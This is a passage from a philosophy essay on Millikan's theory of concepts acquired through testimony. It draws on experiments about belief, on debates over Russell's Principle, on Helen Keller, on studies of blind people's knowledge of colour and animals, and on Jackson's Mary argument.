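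Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone (1990) had volunteers learn supposed facts about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials, a tone sounded at about that moment and the volunteers had to press a button. Later, they correctly identified true sentences about as often when the tone had interrupted them (58%) as when it had not (55%). But for false sentences, the interruption reduced correct answers from 55% to 35%. If people stored every sentence neutrally until they learned the verdict, one would expect the interruption to affect true and false sentences alike.

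In a 1993 study, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone tested whether such mistakes affect people's decisions. Volunteers read crime reports in which false statements were printed in red, and some had to watch for a particular digit at the same time. These distracted readers recommended about eleven years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. Readers without the extra task recommended about seven and six years, respectively.

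Later experiments suggest that people do not automatically believe everything they understand. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) pointed out that learning that a monishna is not a star gives a person almost nothing to remember, whereas learning that a man is not alive tells her that he is dead. When they used statements that were informative even if false, interruptions no longer made people misremember false statements as true. Tobias Richter and colleagues (2009) found that distraction did not have Gilbert's effect when readers knew enough about the subject to recognise a false claim. Marion Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with sentences that varied in plausibility. Interrupted volunteers tended to remember implausible sentences as false, though Spinoza's view implies that they would accept them at first.

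On balance, people seem to easily accept statements that are unfamiliar but plausible, and can resist others very quickly. This fits Sperber's idea that hearers filter what people tell them, but gives less support to Jacob's claim that understanding requires thinking about the speaker's mind, because a reader can reject an implausible sentence on a screen without thinking about who wrote it.

### If understanding is inference after all

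Suppose Jacob is right that hearers always infer what speakers mean. The dormouse reader would then have to infer what her colleague intends to tell her, judge that he knows about animals, and conclude that African dormice are nocturnal. She would still get information about African dormice, which is all Millikan's theory of concepts requires.

Millikan's theory also allows people to recognise substances by inference. In her reply to commentators, she mentions someone who notices that some stuff has turned green and infers that it contains copper. She counts being ready to make this inference as part of a person's conception of copper, because it helps them keep track of the metal. If reasoning from a green stain can be a way of recognising copper, then reasoning from a colleague's remark can be a way of recognising information about dormice. The limited claim therefore doesn't depend on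 whether understanding speech is perceiving. Jacob similarly thinks Millikan could keep her broader theory of signs while accepting Grice's account of understanding.

The inferential account has its own difficulty with new words. To infer that her colleague believes that African dormice are nocturnal, the hearer must already be able to think about African dormice. She could instead think that he believes this about "whatever he calls African dormice", but that brings back the kind of description that Millikan rejects. A defender of Grice could say that hearing the new word gives her a new mental label for the animal, which she can then use to work out what he means. Millikan would have little reason to object, since the hearer would have the beginnings of a concept before finishing her inference.

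Giving up the comparison with perception would nevertheless weaken Millikan's case. She argues that children know too little about speakers to use the description "whatever people call molybdenum", and this argument would be much less convincing if children had to reason about speakers' minds to understand speech at all.

The general claim would be weakened more. A thinker who could understand speech only by reasoning about speakers would need some idea of speakers and their intentions before she could learn anything from what they said. She could not get these first ideas from speech, so they would have to be inborn or come from other experience. If Millikan is right that a hearer can go straight from a sentence to a thought about the world, this obstacle disappears, though the thinker would still need substance templates.

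## How little a hearer can know and still have the concept

Millikan thinks a person needs only a word, the right substance template and some grammar to have a substance concept. By this standard, a newspaper reader can have the concept of molybdenum even if everything she can say about the metal is also true of zinc. Several philosophers and psychologists think she would need to know more to share the concept, or even to think about molybdenum.

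### Perner's three-year-olds

Josef Perner, in his commentary on Millikan's 1998 article, agrees that a child can have a concept of something without understanding what holds it together, but he thinks the child must know enough to pick the thing out as finely as adults do. His example is the word "think", which three-year-olds mostly use correctly. Perner holds that they can't yet tell a false belief from pretence, because they don't see that a person can take something false to be true. If a child this age hears that a boy thinks there are biscuits in an empty tin, she may store this with what she knows about pretending. Perner calls her concept "prelief", because it covers both belief and pretence, so she doesn't yet have the adult concept even though she uses the word.

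Millikan replies that concepts improve by degrees, which allows for such confusions. She accepts that people often start by treating several things as one, as chemists did with oxygen and other substances that make things burn. But she sees no reason why someone who has confused a pair of twins must define each twin by a set of features to tell them apart.

Belief is not a substance, so Perner's example does not test Millikan's theory directly. But it does show that different words help a hearer distinguish two things only if she stores what she hears about each one separately. An adult who thinks "hare" is a country word for "rabbit" knows both words but still treats the animals as one kind.

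Millikan's minimum is a little more demanding than it sounds, because the hearer must also bring together what she hears on different occasions. Papineau and Shea describe Millikan's case of Zak, a philosophy professor who has lost part of his memory after a stroke. Every morning he reads his doctor's name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but he never remembers having met him. Millikan thinks Zak cannot reidentify the doctor, although he uses the right name every day.

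### Knowing which thing one is thinking of

Gareth Evans asked for much more. In *The Varieties of Reference* he defended what he called Russell's Principle, that a person can think about an object only if she knows which object it is. For Evans, this meant she must be able to distinguish it from all other things, whether by perceiving it, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing a fact that is true only of it. Textor's *The Semantic Challenge to Russell's Principle* starts from Bertrand Russell's own, stricter principle, that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything in it. Evans was writing about individual objects, but if his demand also applies to metals, the newspaper reader does not meet it.

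Evans imagined a man who once saw two identical steel balls and now remembers only one. Nothing the man knows about the ball he remembers distinguishes it from the other, so on Evans's view he cannot think about that ball. Sainsbury replies that the man is thinking about the ball his memory comes from, whether or not he would identify it as the source of his memory. Millikan would presumably agree, since she holds that Bing is thinking of Tweedledee simply because Tweedledee is the man he met.

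Kripke's best-known example against such requirements is a speaker who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, which is true of many people. Evans again answered that this speaker can refer to Feynman but not think about him. Sainsbury finds this distinction impossible to apply. If a lecturer introduces David Hume to a class and the students then write essays about him, Evans would have to say that some essays express thoughts about Hume while others only refer to him, yet nobody could tell which essays express such thoughts.

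Sainsbury also argues that the principle may exclude hardly anyone. Evans allowed that a thinker can meet it by knowing what it would be for the object to be identical with something she has picked out by its kind, place and time. Kripke's speaker surely knows what it would be for Feynman to be the person standing in front of him now. Evans would need to explain why that is not enough, and Sainsbury cannot find a plausible explanation.

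Few philosophers follow Evans on this point. *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2017) defends him, arguing that critics have misread the principle as an account of what fixes reference, when Evans meant it as a condition on objective thought. If that is right, Millikan cannot answer him just by pointing out that the reader's information came from molybdenum. She also has to explain what it is for the reader to know what they are thinking about.

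In *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, a 1997 lecture, Millikan says that a person knows what she is thinking of if she can recognise when she is thinking of it again. She cannot compare a thought with its object, but she can combine two thoughts. From "Bill is older than Sam" and "Sam is older than Tom", she can conclude that Bill is older than Tom only if she treats both thoughts as being about the same Sam. A newspaper reader does the same when she combines two facts about molybdenum, even if she can't tell the metal from zinc.

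### When understanding is too poor to share

Social externalists usually require less knowledge for having a concept than Evans did. Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis although he thinks he has it in his thigh. But in the same article Burge recognised a limit. If a sensible man thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink, it would be misleading to report that he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. Millikan's theory offers a reason for the difference. The patient knows that arthritis is a disease, so he can still ask the right questions about it. The other man has the wrong template, so he will ask questions that suit a drink rather than an animal.

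Jessica Brown argued in 2000 that there is a limit to how little people can understand their concepts and still evaluate their own reasoning. Someone who barely understood her concepts could not tell, by reflecting, whether one of her thoughts supported another. This limit applies to a person's concepts as a whole, so it seems to allow a few that she understands badly. The newspaper reader can see that if molybdenum is a metal, it probably conducts electricity, because she understands "metal" and "electricity" fairly well. If she understood every word as poorly as "molybdenum", she could not evaluate much of her reasoning. Brown's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the general claim than to the limited one.

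Sanford Goldberg (2009) also allows that very poor understanding can prevent people from sharing a concept, but he thinks a hearer can be quite ignorant and still share it. If a resident of Leipzig tells a visitor that the linden trees are lovely, the visitor's new belief is about lindens because the resident's was, even if the visitor cannot say what a linden is. According to a review of Goldberg's book *Anti-Individualism*, he bases this kind of deference on the fact that people depend extensively and reliably on what others tell them. He therefore has reason to tolerate ignorance in a hearer whose informants are reliable.

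### Usage the thinker has never noticed

The philosopher Christopher Gauker, another commentator on the 1998 article, worried about facts that affect what a hearer thinks even though she doesn't know them. Millikan says that sentences map onto the world, somewhat as a bee's dance maps onto the location of nectar. Gauker points out that philosophers who say this usually mean that sentences express thoughts, and that those thoughts map onto the world. On that view, what a person is told can affect what she thinks, but the content of her thoughts should not depend on how other people use words in ways she has never detected. Millikan seems to imply that it does. If chemists had used "molybdenum" for tungsten, the reader would have been collecting information about tungsten without knowing it.

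Millikan's comparison of speech with light does not answer this, because usage determines which metal the reader hears about, while light does not determine which animal a child sees. A mirror, which Millikan also mentions, is a better comparison. Its tilt determines which part of the room a person sees in it, even if she has not noticed the mirror. Millikan can also reject Gauker's starting point. She thinks names have functions of their own, so on her view sentences need not get their connection with the world only from the thoughts they express.

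### Ten sentences about sprocks

Suppose that sprocks are a species of animal on a remote island, and that a woman who has never been there finds the word "sprock" on a scrap of paper. She can't tell whether it names an animal, a tool or a family, or whether it is a word at all. On Millikan's view she has no concept of sprocks, because she has no template and so doesn't know what to ask about them. Millikan remarks that any sound could be a name in some community, but that it doesn't follow that every sound has a meaning. If the woman wonders what "sprock" means, she is asking about the word, not about the animals.

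Someone then tells her that a sprock is an animal. She still doesn't know whether sprocks are a species, like badgers, or a grouping like foals or pets. If they are a species, their stomachs are probably alike, whereas pets have very different stomachs. But Millikan asks only for a rough template, and the woman can now wonder what sprocks eat. Perner could object that nothing she knows distinguishes sprocks from other animals. But the word lets her keep them separate, so if she hears that sprocks hibernate, she won't add this to what she knows about badgers. She is plainly ready to learn about sprocks, and whether that readiness already amounts to a concept makes little difference to what she can do.

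Next she hears ten true sentences: sprocks are the size of a hare, come out only at night, live on bark, and so on. When she reads that the island's farmers often wake to find their apple trees stripped, she suspects sprocks. But suppose all ten sentences are also true of a second species on the island, which she has never heard of. Evans would then have to say that she cannot think about sprocks. If somebody added that only sprocks have white tails, she would know a distinguishing fact and could meet his requirement. Yet she would draw the same conclusions from the first ten sentences as before, and it is hard to believe that she has only now begun to think about sprocks. Evans could say that until then she was merely repeating what people had told her, but nobody had told her what was stripping the apple trees, so this case favours Millikan.

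Suppose instead that five of the ten sentences came from a neighbouring island, where people use the same word for a different species. One informant said that sprocks come out only at night, and another, from the second island, said that sprocks dig up turnips. Each was right about the species on their own island. The woman concludes that sprocks dig up turnips at night, which is true of neither species. In Sainsbury's terms, she has mistaken two names that sound alike for a single name, as if she had confused David Hume with some other David.

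She cannot discover her mistake just by thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* discusses a similar case, in which a man called Peter doesn't realise he uses "Pavarotti" for two different people, and so may reason badly without being able to tell. Some philosophers think this counts against externalism, but Millikan thinks it is simply what happens to people. She says she mixes up some of her new students each semester and makes embarrassing mistakes.

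The woman with ten mixed sentences has heard more truths than when she knew only that a sprock is an animal, but her concept is worse in one respect, because she now uses it to infer falsehoods from truths. Perner is right that focus matters as well as the amount of information. But the woman lost focus because of where her information came from, not because she knew too few features of sprocks. She knew just as many when all ten sentences were about one species.

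### Phlogiston

A hearer can also collect information about something that doesn't exist. In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Someone who read their books in 1770 could learn that charcoal was full of phlogiston, that metals lost it when they turned to powder in a fire, and that a candle went out in a closed jar when the air could absorb no more. She could even work out, correctly, that heating the powder with charcoal would give back the metal, although phlogiston has no part in the process.

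On Evans's view, this reader had no adequate idea of phlogiston, because an adequate idea must have an object. Sainsbury thinks this leaves out a large part of ordinary thought. He describes a couple who plan to have a daughter, name her Jane and talk about painting Jane's room, but never conceive a child. Most people would say the couple had been thinking about Jane. When they give up hope, they change their minds about whether the name stands for anyone, but the meaning of the name doesn't change.

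Millikan agrees with Evans that the reader's concept was not a concept of anything. But this reader, like the one who learned the word "caloric", would have thought she was recognising the same stuff again. So if knowing what one is thinking of consists in recognising it again, as Millikan says, people can be wrong about whether they know what they are thinking of.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected oxygen, which he called "dephlogisticated air." Millikan gives "dephlogisticated" as an example of a word that corresponds to no real property. Yet what Priestley learned about the gas came from oxygen, so her theory seems to imply that he had a concept of oxygen under a misleading name.

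### How people test their concepts

Millikan accepts that nobody can find out by reflection alone whether a concept is empty, equivocal or redundant. In her lecture, whose title she reused for the seventh chapter of *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, she explains how we can find out through experience. Suppose a mercury thermometer, a gas thermometer and a metal strip all read forty degrees in the same bath of water. They work in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that temperature is something real. The person reading them needs no theory of heat. Likewise, a box that feels cubical also looks cubical, and keeps looking cubical from other angles.

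Millikan thinks people can test a concept whenever they can reach the same judgment by independent methods. If the concept is empty, they will usually find few different ways to apply it. If it is equivocal, they will run into contradictions that depend on how or where they look. If two concepts are of one thing, the same properties will turn up under both, and none will conflict. She is arguing against the view, which she finds in Carl Hempel and W. V. Quine, that experience tests only whole theories. If that view were right, people might have to wait for a finished science to learn whether they were thinking about anything.

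To notice a contradiction, a person has to know which properties exclude each other. Someone who picks up an apple in the dark doesn't see that it is red, but she can't conclude from this that it isn't red. She would have to see that it is some other colour. So she can test her concept of apples only together with concepts of some of their properties. She doesn't have to know that her concept has passed a test, any more than she has to know how her eyes focus.

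Millikan treats believing what one is told as another way of reaching a judgment, and agreement from others as further confirmation. Suppose one informant tells the woman who has merged two species that sprocks lay eggs, and another tells her that they bear live young. She can infer from her template for animal species that something is probably wrong, and ask where each informant saw the animals. If the conflicting reports come from different islands, she has found what Millikan describes as the sign of an equivocal concept, and she can separate the two species without seeing either.

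But agreement between witnesses is good evidence only if they are independent. Thermometers that work in different ways are unlikely to share a fault, whereas ten people who agree about sprocks may all have read the same guidebook. The chemists of 1770 agreed about phlogiston partly because they had learned chemistry from one another. A hearer can ask her informants how they know, though their answers are also testimony. Someone who has only books can't ask, and when two books seem to conflict, she may be unable to tell whether one is wrong or they are about different things.

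Chemists eventually found that metals gain weight when they burn, although according to phlogiston theory they should lose phlogiston. Some defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Testimony about this could lead someone who knew about phlogiston only from books to doubt that it existed, but only after somebody had weighed the metal.

None of this shows that a hearer must test a concept before she has it. Millikan separates having a concept from being able to justify judgments made with it, and the woman can think about sprocks even if she never questions her informants. The general claim faces a greater difficulty. This woman has seen eggs and knows night from day, so when her informants contradict one another, she has reason to suspect the word "sprock". Millikan also thinks practical success can test a concept without the help of any other concept. An animal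 that has learned how to deal with something finds out whether it has recognised it again by whether the same treatment works. Someone who had acquired all her concepts from words would have no concepts tested in this way to start from. When she met a contradiction, she would be no better placed than Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary.

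## What blind and deafblind people know about things they cannot perceive

Nobody learns every concept from words. Even a person who can neither see nor hear can touch, taste and smell. But people blind since birth talk about colours, lightning and giraffes, and psychologists have tested how much they know about these things.

### Helen Keller

Millikan uses Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, as a test case. Keller mentioned clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red, and Millikan asks whether Keller used these words to express the same concepts as other English speakers do. Millikan concludes that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways. On her theory, Keller could think about clouds as long as something in her mind was collecting information about them, however that information reached her.

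Keller could see and hear until an illness left her deafblind at nineteen months, as she explains in her autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903). By then she could walk and say a few words, and she believed that she still remembered glimpses of green fields, sky and trees. She lost all her speech except the word "water", which she continued to pronounce "wah-wah".

For the next five years she had almost no language, but she learned a great deal by touch and smell. She found the first violets by their scent and could pick out her own clothes from the family's clean laundry. She also invented signs. To ask for ice cream, she pretended to work the freezer and shivered. To suggest hunting for guinea-fowl eggs, she put her doubled hands on the ground to mean something round in the grass. By Millikan's standard, she already had concepts of eggs and ice cream, since she recognised them again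 and used what she had learned about them.

Anne Sullivan became Helen Keller's teacher in 1887, when Keller was six. *Helen Keller and the seeing hand* (Krznaric, 2011) quotes the passage from Keller's autobiography in which Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a spout and spelled "water" into the other. Keller suddenly understood that the spelling meant "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand". She already knew water by touch and had once had a word for it, so she did not acquire the concept from a word that day. She learned that things have names, which later allowed her to read about things she could never touch.

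Keller's descriptions of her mind before that day conflict. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she wrote, "Before my teacher came to me, I did not know that I am," and added that she had had neither will nor intellect. Yet in her autobiography she describes locking her mother in the pantry for three hours and laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. An article in Nautilus argues from such passages that her intellect was fully active well before Sullivan arrived. Keller was also recalling events from some twenty years earlier, and she warned readers that she could not easily tell fact from imagination in her earliest memories. Her testimony is therefore weak evidence that people cannot think without language.

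Some people objected to Helen Keller writing about moonbeams and rainbows. She answered that by the same reasoning she should not talk about mansions because she was poor, or read about Paris because she could not go there (reprinted in Library of America's *From Helen Keller*, 2024). She admitted, however, that she could guess the meaning of words for sights and sounds "only from analogy and fancy". She also thought she could hardly avoid such words, arguing that much of English vocabulary goes back to words for seeing and hearing (Library of America, 2024). But the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was himself blind, complained in the 1930s that schools trained blind children to repeat visual words that were unreal to them.

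Keller's reply works well for Paris. She knew streets, houses and rivers by touch, and a sighted reader who had never left Alabama would also have had to rely on books. The reply is weaker for rainbows, because she could not perceive colour by touch or smell. She used colour words sensibly in her books, but a reader cannot tell from them how much she understood. Her nineteen months of sight may also have helped her understand colour. Later researchers avoided this last problem by studying people who had been blind from birth or soon after.

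### What a blind child means by "look"

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" meant the way they feel. Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, tested a similar idea about verbs of seeing by following three blind children from about eighteen months to five years. After a mild delay, the children's speech developed much as it does in sighted children, and they said "look" and "see" at about the usual age.

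To find out what one of these children meant by "look", Landau and Gleitman gave the same instructions to her, at age three, and to four blindfolded sighted three-year-olds. When told to look at a table, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and moved her hands all over it. When told to touch the table, she only tapped or banged it. When told to touch it but not look at it, she banged it, and when told she could now look, she explored its surfaces. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated these tests with a three-year-old blind boy, who also used his hands when she asked him to look at something.

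The girl knew that other people look in a different way from her. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to let her mother see the back of her trousers. When told to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she placed her body between her mother and the object.

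Landau and Gleitman watched fifteen hours of video to find out how the girl could have learned this. Her mother said "look" when something was within the girl's reach, but she also said "play" and "put" in those circumstances, so they did little to distinguish the words. The mother's sentences were more helpful, because she said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". A child who notices this can work out that seeing, unlike putting, is a way of finding out facts. This supports Millikan's view that a learner needs some grammar as well as the word.

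However, the girl did not learn about sight from sentences alone. She could hold things up or hide them, and notice what her mother did. She could also learn about space without sight or speech. In *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child*, Landau, Spelke and Gleitman (1984) found that a blind two-year-old who had walked certain paths between objects could then find new routes between them. Also, detailed tests of one girl, repeated with one boy, can show only that some blind children understand "look" so well, not that most do.

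Blind adults know the meanings of visual verbs in fine detail. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar such words were. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) describes the two groups' answers as virtually indistinguishable. Both groups knew, for example, that staring lasts longer than peeking and that a flash is more intense than a glow.

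### Furry elephants

Animals are closer to Millikan's own examples. Few people, blind or sighted, have touched a rhinoceros, but sighted people have seen pictures of one. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny tested twenty adults blind from birth, twenty sighted adults of similar age and education, and another thirty-five sighted people online. The blind participants read the animals' names in Braille.

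The blind participants knew a great deal about the animals' sizes. Fifteen of the twenty blind participants and nineteen of the twenty sighted ones ranked elephants as bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows. On average, sighted participants' size rankings agreed 81% with the online group's, while blind participants' rankings agreed 50%.

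In another task, participants sorted thirty animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Kim and colleagues scored how closely the two groups' piles matched, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. They also scored how easy each property was to describe, with higher scores when sighted people used fewer words for their piles and agreed more on which words to use.

| Property | Match between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
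|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour, although it was the easiest property to describe. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people told them, one would expect them to know most about colour. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings. This doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

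The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. When asked whether various animals had fur, skin, feathers or scales, 30% of them said that elephants had fur, and 50% said that hippos did. These were reasonable guesses, since most mammals have fur. But the blind participants were no more likely than the sighted ones to say that a bird had fur or skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, whereas most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. For sharks, inference was more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while most sighted ones said that they have skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

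In Millikan's terms, these participants were using a substance template. They knew what to ask about an elephant and used what they knew about mammals to guess the answer. Those who guessed wrong had a false belief about elephants, but they still seem to have been thinking about elephants.

Several critics doubted that the participants relied so much on inference. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. People say "white elephant" more often than "grey elephant", presumably because everyone is expected to know that elephants are grey. Blind people may therefore learn from descriptions and do badly on colour because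 the descriptions are unhelpful. This answers the argument from colour well, but it does not explain why a blind person would think that hippos have fur.

Ostarek and colleagues also pointed out that blind people must first learn which animals are mammals, and probably learn this from what others say. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, suggested how people could learn this from language. The study used simple computer programs that learn about words by predicting which other words appear near them. The programs' similarity scores for animals partly matched the judgments of both blind and sighted people, much more for shape than for colour. The scores also partly matched how closely the animals are related. For words such as "sparkle", the programs' results correlated 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's,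 although the two groups' judgments correlated 0.90 with each other.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al.*, agreed that language is probably a key source of what blind people know about appearance. But they noted that on every property the blind and sighted groups were more like each other than like the program, and that the program made mistakes people never make, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. Lewis and colleagues had shown that text contains this information, but not that blind people get it by tracking which words occur together. Either way, language provided much of what the participants knew about animals they had never touched, which supports the limited claim.

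Kim and colleagues' study does not support the general claim. The participants had felt fur on dogs and cats, so when they heard that bears have fur, they knew what fur was. Locke similarly thought that a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, because he had felt shapes, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues admit that their results do not fully rule out Locke's explanation of why the groups disagreed most about colour.

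### Bananas, stop signs and fairy-tale books

Colour is therefore a harder test, since blind people cannot learn about it through their other senses. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt 2021) describes a later study in which Kim and other colleagues asked twenty people blind from birth and nineteen sighted people about the colours of 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with almost all of the sighted participants.

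Blind and sighted people had similar ideas about why things have the colours they do. Both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, but that two books might well not be. When asked why stop signs and similar objects have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind participant thought polar bears were black, but gave a sensible reason, that being black would help them absorb heat and stay warm.

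Kim and her colleagues also asked participants to imagine visiting a remote island and finding a green gem that the islanders used for power, and a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. Both groups again expected a second object of the same kind to match the first in colour more often when the kind was natural or its colour had a use. The researchers had made these objects up, so nobody could have remembered a description of them. The blind participants must have applied a general understanding of colour to new cases.

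Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested this understanding further by asking nineteen people blind from birth and fifty-nine sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The sixty objects were paired by similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual, or fruit sweets with painkillers. Both groups gave more colours to objects for which colours are useful, and the difference was just as large among blind participants. A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours attract a child's attention. On average, blind participants' answers correlated 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Answers from a text-only version of the language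 model GPT-4 were less similar to people's.

Blind people seem to make less use of colour in their thinking than sighted people do, even when they know the facts about it. In a 2007 study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age tend to judge red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but to a lesser extent.

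### Colour knowledge in the brain

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store knowledge about colour, such as the fact that roses are red, in two ways. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) compared sighted people with people who had been blind since birth or early childhood. Some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while a region near the front of the left temporal lobe did so in both groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that the brain has one system for knowledge from the senses and another for knowledge from language and reasoning.

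This is evidence against the strong form of concept empiricism, on which every concept includes some sensory representation. It is not decisive, because brain scans show which areas are active, not what form the knowledge takes. An empiricist could say that blind people remember how colour words sound, or think of red as something like heat.

Later work suggests that the two systems are closely connected. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* compared 33 stroke patients with 35 healthy people. According to Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain*, people with stronger connections between language regions and a visual region had better knowledge of objects' colours, and problems with recognising colours did not explain this. So even sighted people may need language to store or use some of what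 they have learned by looking.

Blindness also seems to leave intact the brain's broad division between kinds of things. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, scanned 21 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people while they judged how similar words were. Animal names produced a distinctive pattern of activity in both groups, even though the groups disagreed most about birds, which the blind participants tended to find more alike. The largest behavioural differences also seem to concern animals. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025) found that when blind people listed what they knew about various things, they mentioned fewer perceptible features of animals than sighted people did.

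### Mary and the tomato

None of these experiments shows whether blind people know what red looks like, since they could answer every question about stop signs correctly without knowing this. If some concept of red requires having seen red, nobody can acquire it from words.

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson made this problem famous in 1982 with a story about a scientist called Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. One day she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would then learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later rejected this conclusion, but philosophers still discuss the argument.

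Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who was born completely colour-blind, was in a situation close to Mary's. He wrote that he knew the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision thoroughly, but that this did not help him understand what colours really are.

Many philosophers who think that all facts are physical answer Jackson by saying that Mary gains a new concept rather than a new fact. In the room, she could think about the experience of seeing red only as a brain process, but after she leaves she can also think about that process in terms of what it is like to undergo it. Philosophers call the new concept a phenomenal concept and usually hold that people can have one only if they have had the experience.

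In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), Derek Ball denied that there are concepts a person can have only after having the relevant experience. His argument applies Burge's social externalism to Mary. Burge's patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but he still has the concept of arthritis because he belongs to a community that uses the word correctly. Mary understands "what it is like to see red" much better than the patient understands "arthritis". She can discuss it with people who have seen red, and she will accept their corrections. So she has the concept they express by these words before she sees red herself, which means that it is not a phenomenal concept.

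Mary's curiosity supports this argument. While still in the room, she can wonder what it is like to see red. When she sees the tomato, she finds out what she wanted to know. This seems to require that her question and its answer are about the same thing, and that she could already think about it when she asked. Ball concludes that physicalists need a different answer to Jackson, though he thinks Jackson's argument also depends on phenomenal concepts and so fails if there are none.

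### Two concepts of red?

One reply is that sighted people have two concepts where Ball sees one. Chalmers had drawn such a distinction in 2003. When a sighted person says "red", she may be thinking of whatever quality her community calls by that name, or of the quality directly, by how it looks. Mary has the first concept in her room and gains the second when she sees the tomato. When she discovers that seeing red is like *this*, she learns that both concepts are of the same quality, much as astronomers learned that the evening star and the morning star are the same object. On this view, Ball has shown only that words can provide the first concept.

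Ball could answer that Mary needs no special concept to think "this", since people can point to anything in front of them, including a plant they have never heard of. But Mary also gains something that lasts after the tomato is gone. She can remember how it looked and recognise the same colour in a rose a week later. Before, she could have identified the rose's colour only with instruments or by asking someone.

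Millikan's distinction between concepts and conceptions suggests a way to describe what Mary gains when she sees red. Someone who learns to recognise her neighbour's footsteps gains a new way of recognising him, not a new concept of him. Mary has likewise gained a new way of recognising red. Defenders of phenomenal concepts will object that this leaves out the most important thing, because seeing red seems to reveal what it is like to see red, whereas footsteps do not reveal what a neighbour really is. Millikan's distinction does not answer this objection, but it shows that someone can accept that Mary learns something without agreeing that she gains a concept.

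Torin Alter objected in 2013 that Ball's argument matters less than it seems, even if Ball is right that Mary has the concept all along. A person can have a concept without fully understanding it because she relies on her community, as Burge's patient does. Jackson and his physicalist critics can then say instead that Mary lacks full mastery of the concept until she has the experience, and go on disagreeing about what this implies.

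Alter seems to be right, because Mary's ignorance differs from the patient's. The doctor can correct the patient by telling him that arthritis affects only the joints, but nothing anyone tells Mary will remove her ignorance, since she has already read everything about color. So words may give people the concept of red without, it seems, giving them everything that sighted people understand by it. This is close to Chalmers's view that his imaginary being without senses could at best partially grasp redness.

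The same question arises for the few people born unable to feel pain. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve of them. They could judge how much pain someone was in from the person's face about as well as other people could. But when they read descriptions of injuries, they tended to underestimate how much the injuries would hurt, and their estimates varied more than other people's. They knew what pain was well enough to recognise it in others and talk about it, but their knowledge helped them less when they had only a verbal description.

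### Why metals and animals are different

A newspaper reader who has never seen molybdenum also lacks a metallurgist's knowledge of what the metal looks like. But its appearance is an unimportant property. Zinc looks much the same, and a blind chemist could study molybdenum for years without missing anything that makes it molybdenum rather than another metal. Nobody proposes a special concept of molybdenum that only people who have seen it can have.

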